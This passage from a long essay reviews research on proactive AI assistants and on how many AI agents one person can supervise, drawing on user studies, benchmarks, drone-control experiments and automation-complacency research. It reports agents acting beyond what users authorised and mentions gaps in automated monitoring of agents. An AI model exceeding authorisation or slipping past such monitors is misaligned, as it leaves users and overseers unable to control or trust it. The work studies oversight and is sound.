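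However, the proactive assistants could see the students' code, and the ordinary chat assistant could not. One student called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" because it did not know what the student was trying to do. Some of the gain, perhaps most of it, may therefore have come from access to the code rather than from initiative.

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, asked 18 programmers to do one task with each of three versions of the same system. The first answered requests, the second also intervened on its own, and the third added a visible cursor for the AI and separate conversations attached to particular parts of the code. Participants rated how disruptive each was on a scale of one to seven:

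| Version | Disruption rating | Time to interpret each AI response |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers requests only** | 1.56 | 34.5 seconds |
| **Also intervenes** | 4.61 | 19.8 seconds |
| **Intervenes and shows what it is doing** | 3.78 | 18.7 seconds |

The programmers took in unrequested help faster, which Pu and colleagues describe as greater efficiency. But task times were around 17 minutes and did not differ significantly between the versions. The visible cursor made participants more aware of what the AI was doing. Its effect on disruption is less certain, because the difference between the second and third ratings could be due to chance in a group this small.

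The two proactive versions intervened 398 times without a request. Programmers used 53 per cent of these interventions and ignored or missed 35 per cent. The other 12 per cent disrupted their work. Interventions worked well when they came after someone had changed several lines or had just run the program. But intervening after every completed block of code produced many messages that merely acknowledged the block, and people ignored about half of them.

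Pauses were a particularly poor signal. Pu and colleagues expected an idle programmer to have attention to spare, but participants said they were often thinking hard when they stopped typing. Chen and colleagues also used pauses, but their students mostly liked the result. The students had less than half an hour to complete set exercises, so they may have been quicker to accept help. A list of suggestions in a side panel may also be easier to ignore than an agent that edits the code.

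Debugging accounted for 26 per cent of interactions between people and the AI but only 7 per cent of disruptions. When a program fails, both the person and the AI can see that help is needed. Writing new code accounted for the most disruptions, about a third, but also for 38 per cent of interactions, so these figures are not evidence that it is an unusually bad time to intervene.

### Five days in real workplaces

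These experiments used set tasks. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers through five days of their normal work in 2025, using an editor made by JetBrains, which employed some of the researchers. The assistant could offer to improve the code at three points, and the logs record what the developers did with 229 offers:

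| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Developer engaged | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After saving a finished change to the project's history** | 155 | 52% | Not stated |
| **After giving the AI an unclear instruction** | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| **After rejecting an edit by the AI** | 39 | 31% | 62% |

People are ready to review a piece of work when they have just finished it, but they may not want more of the AI's work right after rejecting some. One developer said that offers made after a rejection felt "like advertisement". The pattern changed little over the five days, which suggests that people were reacting to the timing and not only to the novelty.

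Developers who opened an offer counted as engaging with it, whether or not they found it useful. In the final survey, 66 per cent of the developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27 per cent rated the suggestions as reliable. Developers took 45 seconds to interpret suggestions in conversations the assistant had started, compared with 101 seconds in conversations they had started themselves. But the two kinds of conversation may have been about different problems. People tend to ask for help when they are stuck, and an answer to a hard question takes longer to read than a proposal to tidy some code.

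The study had no control group, and its participants already used AI tools at least weekly. The number of machines in active use fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the last. Kuo and colleagues point out that eight participants chose to continue after the study ended. This is encouraging evidence of adoption, but the study did not measure whether anybody's code improved.

### How much help, and in what form

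Language models may tend to help too much even when the timing is reasonable. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, put models in the position of teachers watching someone debug code, do mathematics or solve a brain teaser. The models stepped in earlier and more often than human helpers did, and tended to give the whole solution where people gave a hint. A whole solution serves a programmer with a deadline well but a student badly, even though both may be working on the same problem.

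One remedy is to start with a step so small that a mistake hardly matters. *Jarvis* (2026) tested this with a speaking agent in group discussions. In one part the agent spoke without asking, and in a later part it raised a hand and waited for permission. The average rating on the "not intrusive" scale rose from 3.57 to 4.70, although participants found its timing about equally appropriate in both. Everyone tried the versions in the same order, so they may just have become used to the agent. But the result fits Horvitz's reasoning that acting on a weaker guess is justified when a mistake would do less harm.

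### A thermostat that learned

The Nest thermostat was a simpler, commercial version of the anticipatory heating system that Want and colleagues imagined in 2003. It learned a schedule from how its owners turned the dial and used a sensor to detect when they were out. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people who lived with a Nest, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks.

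The owners generally liked the Nest thermostat, but they found its intelligent features less useful and harder to understand than they had expected. The main difficulty was that the thermostat recorded what people did but not why they did it. If someone turns the heating up on a Tuesday afternoon because she has a fever, a system that learns from her adjustments may treat the higher temperature as her new preference for that time. Some owners invented workarounds for what they saw as the Nest's shortcomings.

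Yang and Newman suggested letting people mark an event as an exception, so that the system would not learn from it. They also wanted the thermostat to explain its behaviour during ordinary use, since few people will study it for its own sake. Their interviews with a small group of early Nest owners show that people can be pleased with a product while getting little from the predictions that distinguish it, which is a good reason not to treat sales as evidence that the predictions work. The interviews cannot establish how often the Nest was wrong or how much fuel it saved.

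### How current agents perform on tests

The best model on the 2024 benchmark that accompanied *Proactive Agent*, now mainly of historical interest, had an F1 score of 66.47. F1 combines the share of offers that people wanted with the share of needs that the agent noticed. *PRISM* (2026) reports that 50.22 per cent of that model's offers were false alarms, which, combined with its F1 score, implies that it noticed every need. An agent can therefore earn a respectable F1 score by offering help at almost every opportunity, if help is wanted about half the time.

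*PRISM* weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed need, and applies slower reasoning only to borderline cases. It raised F1 on this test to 86.61 and reduced false alarms to 22.94 per cent, which means nearly one offer in four was still unwanted.

HALO gives a more detailed picture of the models of 2026. Pei and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios, with the help of a language model, around simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and payment programs. They stopped each scenario at several points and let ten models search for evidence and then remind, prepare, act or do nothing. Twenty trained people judged 8,000 of the responses, one person to each. These are some of the results, as percentages of each model's responses:

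| Model | Did nothing | Too early | Went too far | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 30 | 11 | 7 | 73 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 32 | 11 | 8 | 70 |
| **Grok 4.7** | 4 | 21 | 15 | 65 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 3 | 24 | 16 | 57 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 4 | 28 | 19 | 56 |
| **Qwen 3.5 9B** | 21 | 23 | 12 | 42 |

The judges found 61 per cent of the rejected responses premature, excessive or both. The two best models left the user alone far more often than most of the others. Pei and colleagues compared the two Gemini models at 623 identical points and found that the older one intervened more often by 29 percentage points. It gained about six points from extra interventions that the judges accepted, but lost about 21 by acting where they would have accepted doing nothing. Restraint alone is not enough, though, since the small Qwen model did nothing in a fifth of cases but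 often chose the wrong ones.

The judges rejected some reminders and actions even when they were well timed. The most common fault in these reminders was that they gave too little information to be useful, while the actions had usually gone beyond what the user had authorised. Making an agent more or less cautious across the board would correct one fault and worsen the other.

Assistants that watch continuously also have many chances to be wrong. *Speak When You See It* (2026) tested models that watch a video of someone carrying out a task and decide every five seconds whether to point out a mistake. Qwen 3.8 Max raised at least one false alarm in 52.9 per cent of the steps that contained no mistake, and a much smaller model did so in 56.3 per cent. If a step lasts a minute and each of its 12 checks has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46 per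 cent. A rule that always raised an alarm at 25 seconds, without looking at the video, achieved a higher F1 score than the smaller model.

All these scores depend on what the testers count as the right moment. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) objects that tests of conversational agents usually accept only one right moment, often in invented dialogues. It asked participants in group chats to judge when a given remark would have been welcome. ProAgentBench uses real behaviour, but it scores the content of an agent's help by its similarity to the question the user went on to ask. People do not ask about problems they haven't noticed, so this measure gives no credit for help with those problems, which only a proactive system could provide.

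Simulated users have their own weaknesses. When Tang and colleagues had a language model decide when a user would seek help, its requests were spread more or less at random, whereas real people's came in bursts separated by long gaps. Language models may also be poor judges of trust. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and agent software over simulated periods of seven to ten days. The model acting as judge gave high trust scores to agents that did the work well, and its scores changed little when they exceeded what the user had allowed. People in the team's separate study noticed when an agent did this, and some did not regain their trust after it returned to behaving as they wished.

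### Half of the calculation

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of intervention timing, attributes uneven progress to a division between two groups of researchers who have rarely cited each other. Between 1999 and 2017, one group carefully worked out the downsides of interruptions, but had no assistant that could do much worth interrupting someone for. The group that has built proactive agents since 2024 has capable assistants, but its papers account for only some of the downsides. Some count false alarms, and others count mental effort, breaches of social convention or computing time. The survey found no work that combines them.

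The diagnosis fits the evidence above fairly well. *PRISM* penalises false alarms, but its false-alarm rate counts one during a funeral the same as one during a coffee break. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their acceptability score does not capture the whole balance of benefit, burden and risk. Pu and colleagues counted disruptions, and Kuo and colleagues counted dismissals, but neither count includes the ten or more minutes that someone may need to get back to work.

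An argues that better measurement has to come first. An agent learns from whatever outcome its developers reward, and nobody has a validated measure of whether unrequested help did any good. Acceptance rate is a poor substitute because an agent could score highly by offering only small favours that nobody would bother to refuse. An proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for interrupting users, and has checked that its scoring can distinguish between simple timing policies. This check doesn't show whether the scores match what users would say.

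### Assistants that wait until morning

Companies have released proactive software without waiting for this measure. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025, at first for its highest-paying individual subscribers. OpenAI said Pulse would do research overnight, based on users' past conversations, their feedback and anything they had asked it to remember, and present the results as cards in the morning. Users could also connect their Gmail and Google Calendar, but these connections were off by default.

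Google followed in December 2025 with CC, an experimental agent for people who signed up in the United States and Canada. CC reads the user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive and sends her a summary of the day ahead each morning. The summary may include draft emails and calendar links, but she decides whether to use them. She can also write to CC with requests and corrections.

Both services start work on a daily schedule, and software chooses the content. This design avoids the hardest of the three inferences, because the assistant does not have to recognise a good moment during the day. It also keeps most mistakes minor, since an irrelevant card wastes a few seconds and an unsent draft embarrasses nobody. The user gives her main consent at the start, when she gives the service access to her mail and calendar. That one decision covers years of correspondence, though even a single reply still needs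 her approval before it is sent.

The popularity of these briefings would be weak evidence that they help. A subscriber who opens hers every morning may be saving half an hour, or she may have one more thing to read before work. Companies can easily count openings, but to find out whether the briefing saves time, they would have to withhold it from some people who wanted it.

### An experiment that would decide it

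Mobile health researchers already use experiments to learn when to prompt people. A phone app that encourages exercise can decide at random, at each suitable moment, whether to send a prompt. Researchers then compare how far people walk in the next half hour with and without one. Randomising this decision separates the effect of the prompt from the fact that some moments are better for walking anyway.

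Researchers could run a similar trial of a general assistant by giving several hundred office workers the same model, with the same access to their files, for six months. A third of the workers would have to ask for everything, a third would get a scheduled briefing and could ask for more, and a third would have an assistant that could also act or make offers during the day. Equal access would remove the main weakness of the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Six months would be long enough for novelty to wear off and for people to lose or regain trust.

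Within the last group, the software would sometimes, at random, withhold an action it had rated worthwhile or delay it until the user finished her task. It would also occasionally make a harmless offer when it had predicted that she wanted nothing, so that the researchers could find needs it had missed. The researchers would measure the time spent on each piece of work, including time spent reviewing and correcting what the assistant did. People who did not know which assistant was involved would judge the quality of the work. The researchers would also record stress, actions that users reversed, and complaints from colleagues and clients.

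If the workers who had to ask for help did just as well as the others, Shneiderman's doubts would look justified even for current models. If only the briefing helped, that would support preparing work in advance but not interrupting people with it. If the fully proactive assistant helped with some tasks and hindered others, designers would have a reason to let people and software share the initiative, and they could replace the invented values in Horvitz's table with measured ones.

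The trial could settle questions about reminders and drafts much sooner than questions about serious harm. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 does damage, researchers need about 3,000 actions without any damage. Two hundred people who each receive five actions a day would provide that many in three days. People might reasonably demand a rate below one in a million before an agent moves their savings unasked, and the same group would need more than eight years to show that.

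## How many agents can one person supervise?

Tennenhouse asked how an interface should change when one person supervises thousands of computers or millions of software agents, but he left the question open. Roboticists took up a smaller version of it because they had to decide how many robots to give each operator. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number "fan-out" and worked out what it depends on. Their model does not require the agents to be physical, so it applies to software too.

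### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich imagined a simple robot crossing a field of rocks and trees. Its user gives it a compass direction, and it travels that way until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Neglect time is how long the robot keeps making acceptable progress after she turns to something else. Interaction time is how much attention she must then give it before she can turn away again. If all her robots have the same two times, then:

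fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent works usefully for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, its supervisor can spend those nine minutes attending to nine other agents, so she can keep ten at work. To supervise 1,000 agents, she would need each to run for 999 minutes, or more than 16 hours, for every minute of attention. The million agents per user that Tennenhouse thought "not unreasonable" would each have to run for almost two years per minute of attention. She could also supervise 1,000 agents that run for nine minutes if each then needed only about half a second of her time.

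Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and looks for the length at which the model succeeds half the time. As Zhu and Cai point out, this is not how long anyone can safely leave an agent unattended.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that designers could lengthen it by slowing the robot down, because the robot would take longer to reach the next obstacle. A robot can also seem to be making excellent progress towards its target while heading into a dead end. Neglect time also depends partly on the supervisor. People stepped in early if they distrusted a robot, and sometimes because they saw a dead end before the robot did.

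Interaction time is harder to measure because most of it is thinking, and an observer cannot tell whether someone staring at a screen is planning the robot's route or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich preferred the term "interaction effort" and estimated it indirectly. Researchers give a person more robots than she can use, count how many are working at any time, and put that number into the equation. If she keeps five robots going and each runs for 12 minutes unattended, each must take about three minutes of her attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, also estimated effort from measured fan-out.

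Another method is to measure what else people can do while operating a robot. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance to work out how much of an operator's time a robot leaves free. In an earlier experiment that Olsen and Goodrich describe, Crandall had people do mental arithmetic while driving a robot remotely. Participants completed many more sums when the robot did more of the driving, and they drove slightly better. However, the experiment had very few participants, and each had only one robot.

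### When longer runs need longer reviews

The thousand-agent calculation assumes that an agent needs one minute of attention no matter how long it has been running. That may be true of a robot that only needs a new direction, but an agent that has written code for eight hours usually leaves more to check than one that has worked for ten minutes.

If checking takes a quarter as long as the run, fan-out is 1 ÷ ¼ + 1, or five agents. A 40-minute run needs ten minutes of review and an eight-hour run needs two hours, so one person can supervise five agents in both cases. Better agents that can run for a week don't raise that limit if checking still takes a quarter as long as the run.

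In practice she also needs some time to remember what the agent was doing, whatever the length of the run. If this takes two minutes on top of the review, longer runs do help at first:

| Unattended run | Attention afterwards | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| **8 minutes** | 4 minutes | 3.0 |
| **80 minutes** | 22 minutes | 4.6 |
| **800 minutes** | 202 minutes | 5.0 |

The quarter is an invented figure, and the actual share varies widely between tasks. A supervisor can check a spreadsheet total in seconds even if an agent spent all day finding the numbers, but a subtle change to a program may take longer to understand than it took to write. Whenever review takes a fixed share of the running time, longer runs stop increasing fan-out. To supervise 1,000 agents, she would have to keep that share to about 0.1%.

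This is related to Amdahl's law in computing, which says that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. The technology site The Decoder mentions the law in reporting that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review took a quarter of the time and doesn't get faster, doing everything else instantly would make the whole job only four times faster.

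Olsen and Goodrich identified a similar problem with instructions. A robot that accepted orders in formal logic might run for a long time unattended, but writing the orders could take so much effort that its user would be better off with a simpler robot.

### When several agents need help at once

The basic formula also assumes that each agent needs the supervisor just as she finishes with the previous one, so she is never idle. Real agents get stuck at irregular intervals. Three may need her at once, and then none for several minutes.

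Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much this matters. In the table, agents still run for nine minutes and need one minute of attention on average, but both times vary at random, following an exponential distribution.

| Agents | Share of the time she is busy | Average wait for her | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 48% | 31 seconds | 4.3 |
| **10** | 83% | 2 minutes | 7.5 |
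| **20** | Almost 100% | 10 minutes | 9.0 |

Going from ten agents to twenty adds only one and a half working agents, and each agent then waits ten minutes for a minute of help. The delay may not matter much if the agents are drafting reports, but a drone burns fuel while it circles, and a fault on a web server costs money until someone deals with it.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, and her colleagues therefore added waiting time to the formula:

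fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They counted the time a vehicle spends waiting while the operator reorients herself, deals with other vehicles, or hasn't noticed that it needs her. With a two-minute wait, our nine-minute agents give a fan-out of four instead of ten. But the wait would be much shorter with only four agents, so the calculation has to include how the number of agents affects the wait. The number of agents and the wait are consistent at about six agents, each waiting about 43 seconds.

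This estimate is cautious because the formula counts the time an agent waits in the queue as time that takes up the supervisor's attention, even though she spends it helping another agent. The formula is therefore better for deciding how many agents she can supervise without leaving many idle than for deciding how many would fill her day. A supervisor who pays little for idle agents could reasonably run more.

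### Experiments with drones and missiles

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tried the formula on a simulation in which one person supervised several identical, independent drones. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting happened because operators had lost track of the situation, not because they were busy with another drone. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 per cent. If the simple formula predicts that a supervisor can manage ten drones, the supervisor could therefore manage about six, and in the worst case only three.

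*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. The missiles flew themselves, but the operators had to redirect them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain compared this to air traffic control, where other researchers had found a similar decline as the number of aircraft rose from 10 or 11 to 17.

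They also suggested that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. By this standard, the supervisor in the queueing example would reach her limit at about eight agents, although the simple formula gives a limit of ten.

Far fewer vehicles can strain an operator if they need more help. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005), Dixon, Wickens and Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly one simulated drone and then two, while navigating, searching for targets and monitoring the drones' systems. An autopilot and spoken or sounded alerts each improved mission completion and performance on the task they were meant to support. The autopilot also improved the search for targets. Alerts signal when the operator needs to look, but she still has to do the task herself.

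These experiments do not establish how many software agents one person can supervise. A coding agent can usually wait for attention without causing an accident, so one person may be able to supervise more coding agents than drones. But the drones in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation all did similar work, whereas a programmer with 12 agents repairing 12 different faults has to rebuild her understanding of each fault whenever she returns to it. Olsen and Goodrich thought that recovering context in this way was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

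### Programmers with several agents

Some programmers run several agents at once. Anthropic sorted sessions with its programming tool Claude Code into nine kinds of work, one of which included orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. But few studies vary the number of coding agents per person, as Cummings and Guerlain varied the number of missiles.

Demonstrations usually do not report how much attention people gave the agents, which is the information the fan-out model most depends on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes nine agents that worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem and shared their findings through a forum. Over 800 hours in total, they closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in a week. This is impressive evidence of what the agents could do, but we cannot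 calculate fan-out from it without knowing how much human attention they received.

The best evidence on checking comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers across a mid-sized business software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone adds it. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

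The firm reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, while the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. AI accounted for only part of this increase. Comparing each developer's output before and after adoption, and allowing for company-wide trends, He and colleagues put the gain from AI at about one and a half times.

Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The firm made up the difference largely with automated review:

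| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewed by a person** | 89% | 68% |
| **Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **Reviewed by software** | 19% | 84% |

The percentages alone understate how much reviewing people did. If these shares and the growth in volume start from the same period, then for every 100 changes at the start, people commented on 39 and left 11 without any human review. By the end, those 100 changes had grown to 310, of which people commented on about 65 and left about 99 unreviewed, roughly nine times as many as before.

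After allowing for size, changes written with AI also took about 20 per cent longer to get from their first human review to completion than other changes by the same developer in the same month. So some of the firm's work waited longer and some got less attention, as the model predicts when people have too much to supervise.

It is not clear that the code got worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to fix a bug soon after adding AI-written code than to add a feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss serious incidents and problems that only appear when someone later tries to modify the program. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, or the problems may not have appeared yet.

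The firm gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and had many new projects, so other companies may see a smaller increase in output and less pressure on reviewers. The logs that He and colleagues used recorded lines of code and spending, but not how many agents a developer had running at once. Their findings support the idea that review limits output, but they do not provide an estimate of fan-out.

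Anthropic operates on a much larger scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a similar figure. Neither account says how many people were supervising those agents, or how closely, so the ratio of agents to attentive supervisors is unknown. Dividing the number of agents by the number of employees would not help, because an employee may start an agent without watching it work.

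Mint reports that little of the monitoring reaches people. Software checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000 during the month. A separate system examined the agents' work afterwards and picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached people. If each took an hour to read, one full-time employee could almost keep up, but reviewing flagged transcripts is quite different from supervising 30,000 agents.

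### Grouping

A supervisor can save attention by treating many agents as one. For example, a programmer might have 20 agents update 20 programs to work with a new version of software they all use. If she writes one instruction for all the agents and reads two of the results, she spends much less time per agent than if she instructed and checked each one separately.

However, if one program depended on something that the new version removed, she has only a one in ten chance of picking it. She might not learn of the failure from a report that 95 per cent of the updates succeeded either, because the agent may have counted it as a success. If she wrote the instruction badly, all 20 programs have the same fault. Kephart and Chess worried about this kind of error in the policies of self-managing computers.

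Grouping works best for agents that do the same job under the same conditions. It helps the programmer much less when her agents are repairing 12 unrelated faults, because she learns almost nothing about the other repairs from reading one.

### Review by exception

She could instead look only at agents that seem to need her. Olsen and Goodrich compared this with two other ways of choosing which robot to look at next. A system can show her each robot in turn, so she doesn't have to choose, but this leaves an urgent problem waiting, much as a guard whose screen cycles through security cameras may miss a fast intruder. Or it can show her all the robots and let her choose, which takes longer the more robots there are.

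Alerts avoid both problems if the software can identify the important cases. If Olsen and Goodrich's guard is shown whichever camera detects the most movement, he will spend a windy night looking at trees in the car park. Similarly, a system that reports robots making no progress will keep sending the operator back to one with a broken wheel, when she ought to abandon it.

Alerts also miss agents that are wrong but not stuck. The robot heading quickly into a dead end raises no alarm. Neither does a coding agent that has misread the request, written tests based on that misreading and passed them all. A person would often be most useful in these cases. Reviewing by exception saves the supervisor from checking work that is going well, but it relies on the software to identify that work correctly.

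### Software that checks software

Automated checkers can read everything a thousand agents produce, which no human supervisor could do. According to The Next Web, a retrospective analysis at Anthropic found that an automated check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. That is a useful gain, since existing safeguards had missed all of these bugs, but the check would still have missed about two-thirds of them. The figure also does not measure how many false alarms programmers would have had to read.

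A checker can only find what its designers set it to look for. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring is meant to catch both immediate threats and harmful behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. An agent's honest mistake in interpreting an experiment fits neither category, so a person may still have to read the experiment to find the mistake.

Adding checkers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of faults get past both. If both run on the same model and miss the same faults, 10 per cent still get through. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of combining agents. Using different models should reduce it, though models trained on similar data may still share some mistakes.

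People can test the checkers by reading a random sample of the work that raised no alarm. A supervisor who reads 300 transcripts and finds nothing wrong can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 contains a fault she would have recognised. At 20 minutes each, this takes her 100 hours. The sample does not have to grow with the number of agents, so she needs no more time for 30,000 agents than for 1,000. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is faulty, however, she would have to read 3,000, which would take about six months of full-time work. Sampling also only estimates how often the agents go wrong, and would not stop an agent from doing harm while she was reading about another.

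## Do supervisors notice and correct errors?

A supervisor who reads a sample of her agents' work and finds no mistakes has learned little if she would not have recognised one. Engineers had the same worry about control rooms long before software agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make its operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave her the rest. She must also watch the automatic controls and take over if they fail. She then has to step in mostly in rare and difficult situations, and her everyday work no longer prepares her for them.

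### How practice and awareness fade

An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots the target in both directions. This skill declines without use, so an operator who has only monitored the process for years may control it like a beginner. That operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, and may not know whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

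A supervisor's knowledge also fades. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Even a well-practised operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time to do this.

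Experiments on vigilance have also shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

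Bainbridge argues that if managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the computer's calculations in time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Not all of this applies to software agents. A programmer does not need manual skill to take over from one, and she can usually read its work at her own pace. But she still needs to know the program well enough to recognise a bad change, and she may have gained that knowledge by writing the kind of code the agent now writes for her.

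### Experiments with failing automation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system, a program that offers specialised advice, to help with a navigation task. When the system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought these people understood less most likely because they had gone from actively working on the problem to passively taking in information. How much understanding people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

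That result concerns recovery after a failure, but Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether people notice failures at all. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults followed a target with a joystick and balanced the fuel tanks by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected any that went out of range. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, and the software missed some of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that the gauge's pointer was out of range and press a key.

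In one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It missed two faults in every block for half of these people and seven for the other half. In the other group, it alternated between two and seven misses from block to block. After the fourth block, people whose software varied in reliability were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. People whose software was constant caught far fewer, although both groups had been good at finding faults when they did the whole job themselves. When the software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

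In the group whose software performed consistently, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two faults or seven, so a shortage of faults to find does not fully explain people's inattention. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that people form a view of an automatic system early on and stop questioning it if its behaviour never varies. If so, people may scrutinise a consistently mediocre agent less than one whose performance varies.

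The experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so the experiment shows what happens when supervision competes with other work. This is a realistic condition for a programmer supervising several agents. But the participants worked for only half an hour at a stretch and had just learned the job they were supervising, so the experiment cannot show what happens to an expert over several years.

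In another experiment in the same report, software took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time, and participants afterwards reported any small lapses they had noticed in its work. They reported 50 per cent of the lapses in tracking the target, 40 per cent in watching the gauges and 25 per cent in managing the fuel. Yet when they took the task back, they did it about as well as before. Within minutes of handing over a task, people can therefore miss much of what the automation does, even though they can still do the task themselves.

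Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 studies. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance tended to improve and workload to fall, but people became less aware of what was happening and coped worse when the automation failed. A company that judges a system by its routine operation will therefore see mostly benefits.

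A more accurate agent can leave more errors in the finished work if its supervisor catches a smaller share of them. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 2 per cent of its tasks and its supervisor catches 90 per cent of these mistakes, so they get through in 0.2 per cent of tasks. The company replaces it with an agent that makes harmful mistakes in 0.5 per cent of tasks, but the supervisor comes to rely on it and catches only 40 per cent of them. Mistakes then get through in 0.3 per cent of tasks. The new agent makes a quarter as many harmful mistakes, but the work is safer only if the supervisor catches more than 60 per cent of them.

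These figures are invented, and researchers cannot get real ones for a particular workplace from the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can predict performance in a complex system from data of this kind, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. The experiments are good evidence that the danger exists, but researchers have to study people who supervise software agents to learn how large it is for them.

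### Before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Most used agents every day, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. Some kept a file of standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete. Others just used the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and questioned it, or split a large job into small pieces they could test separately. When an agent could not produce a satisfactory plan, one developer wrote the most important lines of code himself and left the rest to the agent.

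The developers rarely watched an agent at work. Most never chose to read its account of its reasoning, and those who did usually just glanced at it. They suspected trouble if a run took unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, and one developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers could get by with so little watching because they gave agents small, quick tasks. This may work much less well for the longer runs that have since become possible.

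Afterwards, the developers reviewed the work more or less carefully depending on what it was for. One developer approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the code did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes she only wanted to demonstrate. Reviewing was tiring because the developers had not written the code and had to recheck it after each correction in case the agent had changed something else.

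To save time they used shortcuts. The missed errors in this table are illustrations, not cases from the interviews:

| What the developer relies on | What she assumes | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's plan** | The agent followed it | A step that the agent left out |
| **Passing tests** | The tests cover everything important | A page that shows one customer another's address |
| **A quick look at the changes** | Serious problems stand out | One wrong condition among 40 changed files |
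| **The agent's knowledge of an unfamiliar subject** | It knows more than she does | A misused library that she has never used before |

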